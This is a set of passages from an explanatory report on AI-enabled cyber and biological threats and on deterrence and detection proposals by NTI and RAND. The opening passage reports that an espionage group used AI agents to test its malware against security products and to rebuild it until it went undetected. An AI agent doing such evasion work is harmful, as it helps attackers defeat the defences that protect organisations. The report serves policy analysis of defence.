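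In cybersecurity, fixing a flaw protects against skilled attackers better than recognising their tools does. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software. Whenever one did, the agents rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Recognising a known tool therefore hinders such a group very little, while a patch removes the weakness whatever the attacker's skill. However, a patch only protects organisations that have installed it, and criminals rush to attack those that haven't. Patches also don't help against stolen passwords and access keys. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

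### Deterring states, and the groups in between

States can buy materials and train their own specialists, so NTI expects it to be difficult to keep them from biological weapons by controlling materials or knowledge. NTI concentrates on giving states reasons not to want such weapons. One reason is fear of punishment, which depends on investigators being able to establish that an outbreak was deliberate and find out who caused it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn a US research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service for this purpose. Another reason is the expectation that an attack will fail because the target can respond quickly. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also calls for a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons are shown to be effective.

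Deterrence plausibly works on most governments, partly because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. The evidence is thin because nobody can count the attacks that governments secretly decided against. Deterrence is much less likely to work on people who welcome a catastrophe. RAND's analysts found that ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt, while well-funded groups are hard to block. A group that is both ideological and well funded, as Aum Shinrikyo was, could therefore be the hardest to stop.

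For such groups, RAND's most promising proposal may be to combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A few questions about viruses or an unusual DNA order might look harmless alone but suspicious together. If an AI company and a DNA supplier each had an alarm that one in 1,000 honest customers set off, and the alarms were independent, only one honest customer in a million would set off both. The real number would be much higher, because honest virologists both ask about viruses and order viral DNA. Investigators would therefore need other evidence before acting, and the companies would have to share information about many innocent people.

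The plan is also narrow and slow. It covers only attacks that would do at least about ten times the damage of COVID-19, and concentrates on preventing a release. ScholarPeer reports that several of the nine defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but in cybersecurity, open-weight models have caught up with closed ones in much less than four years.
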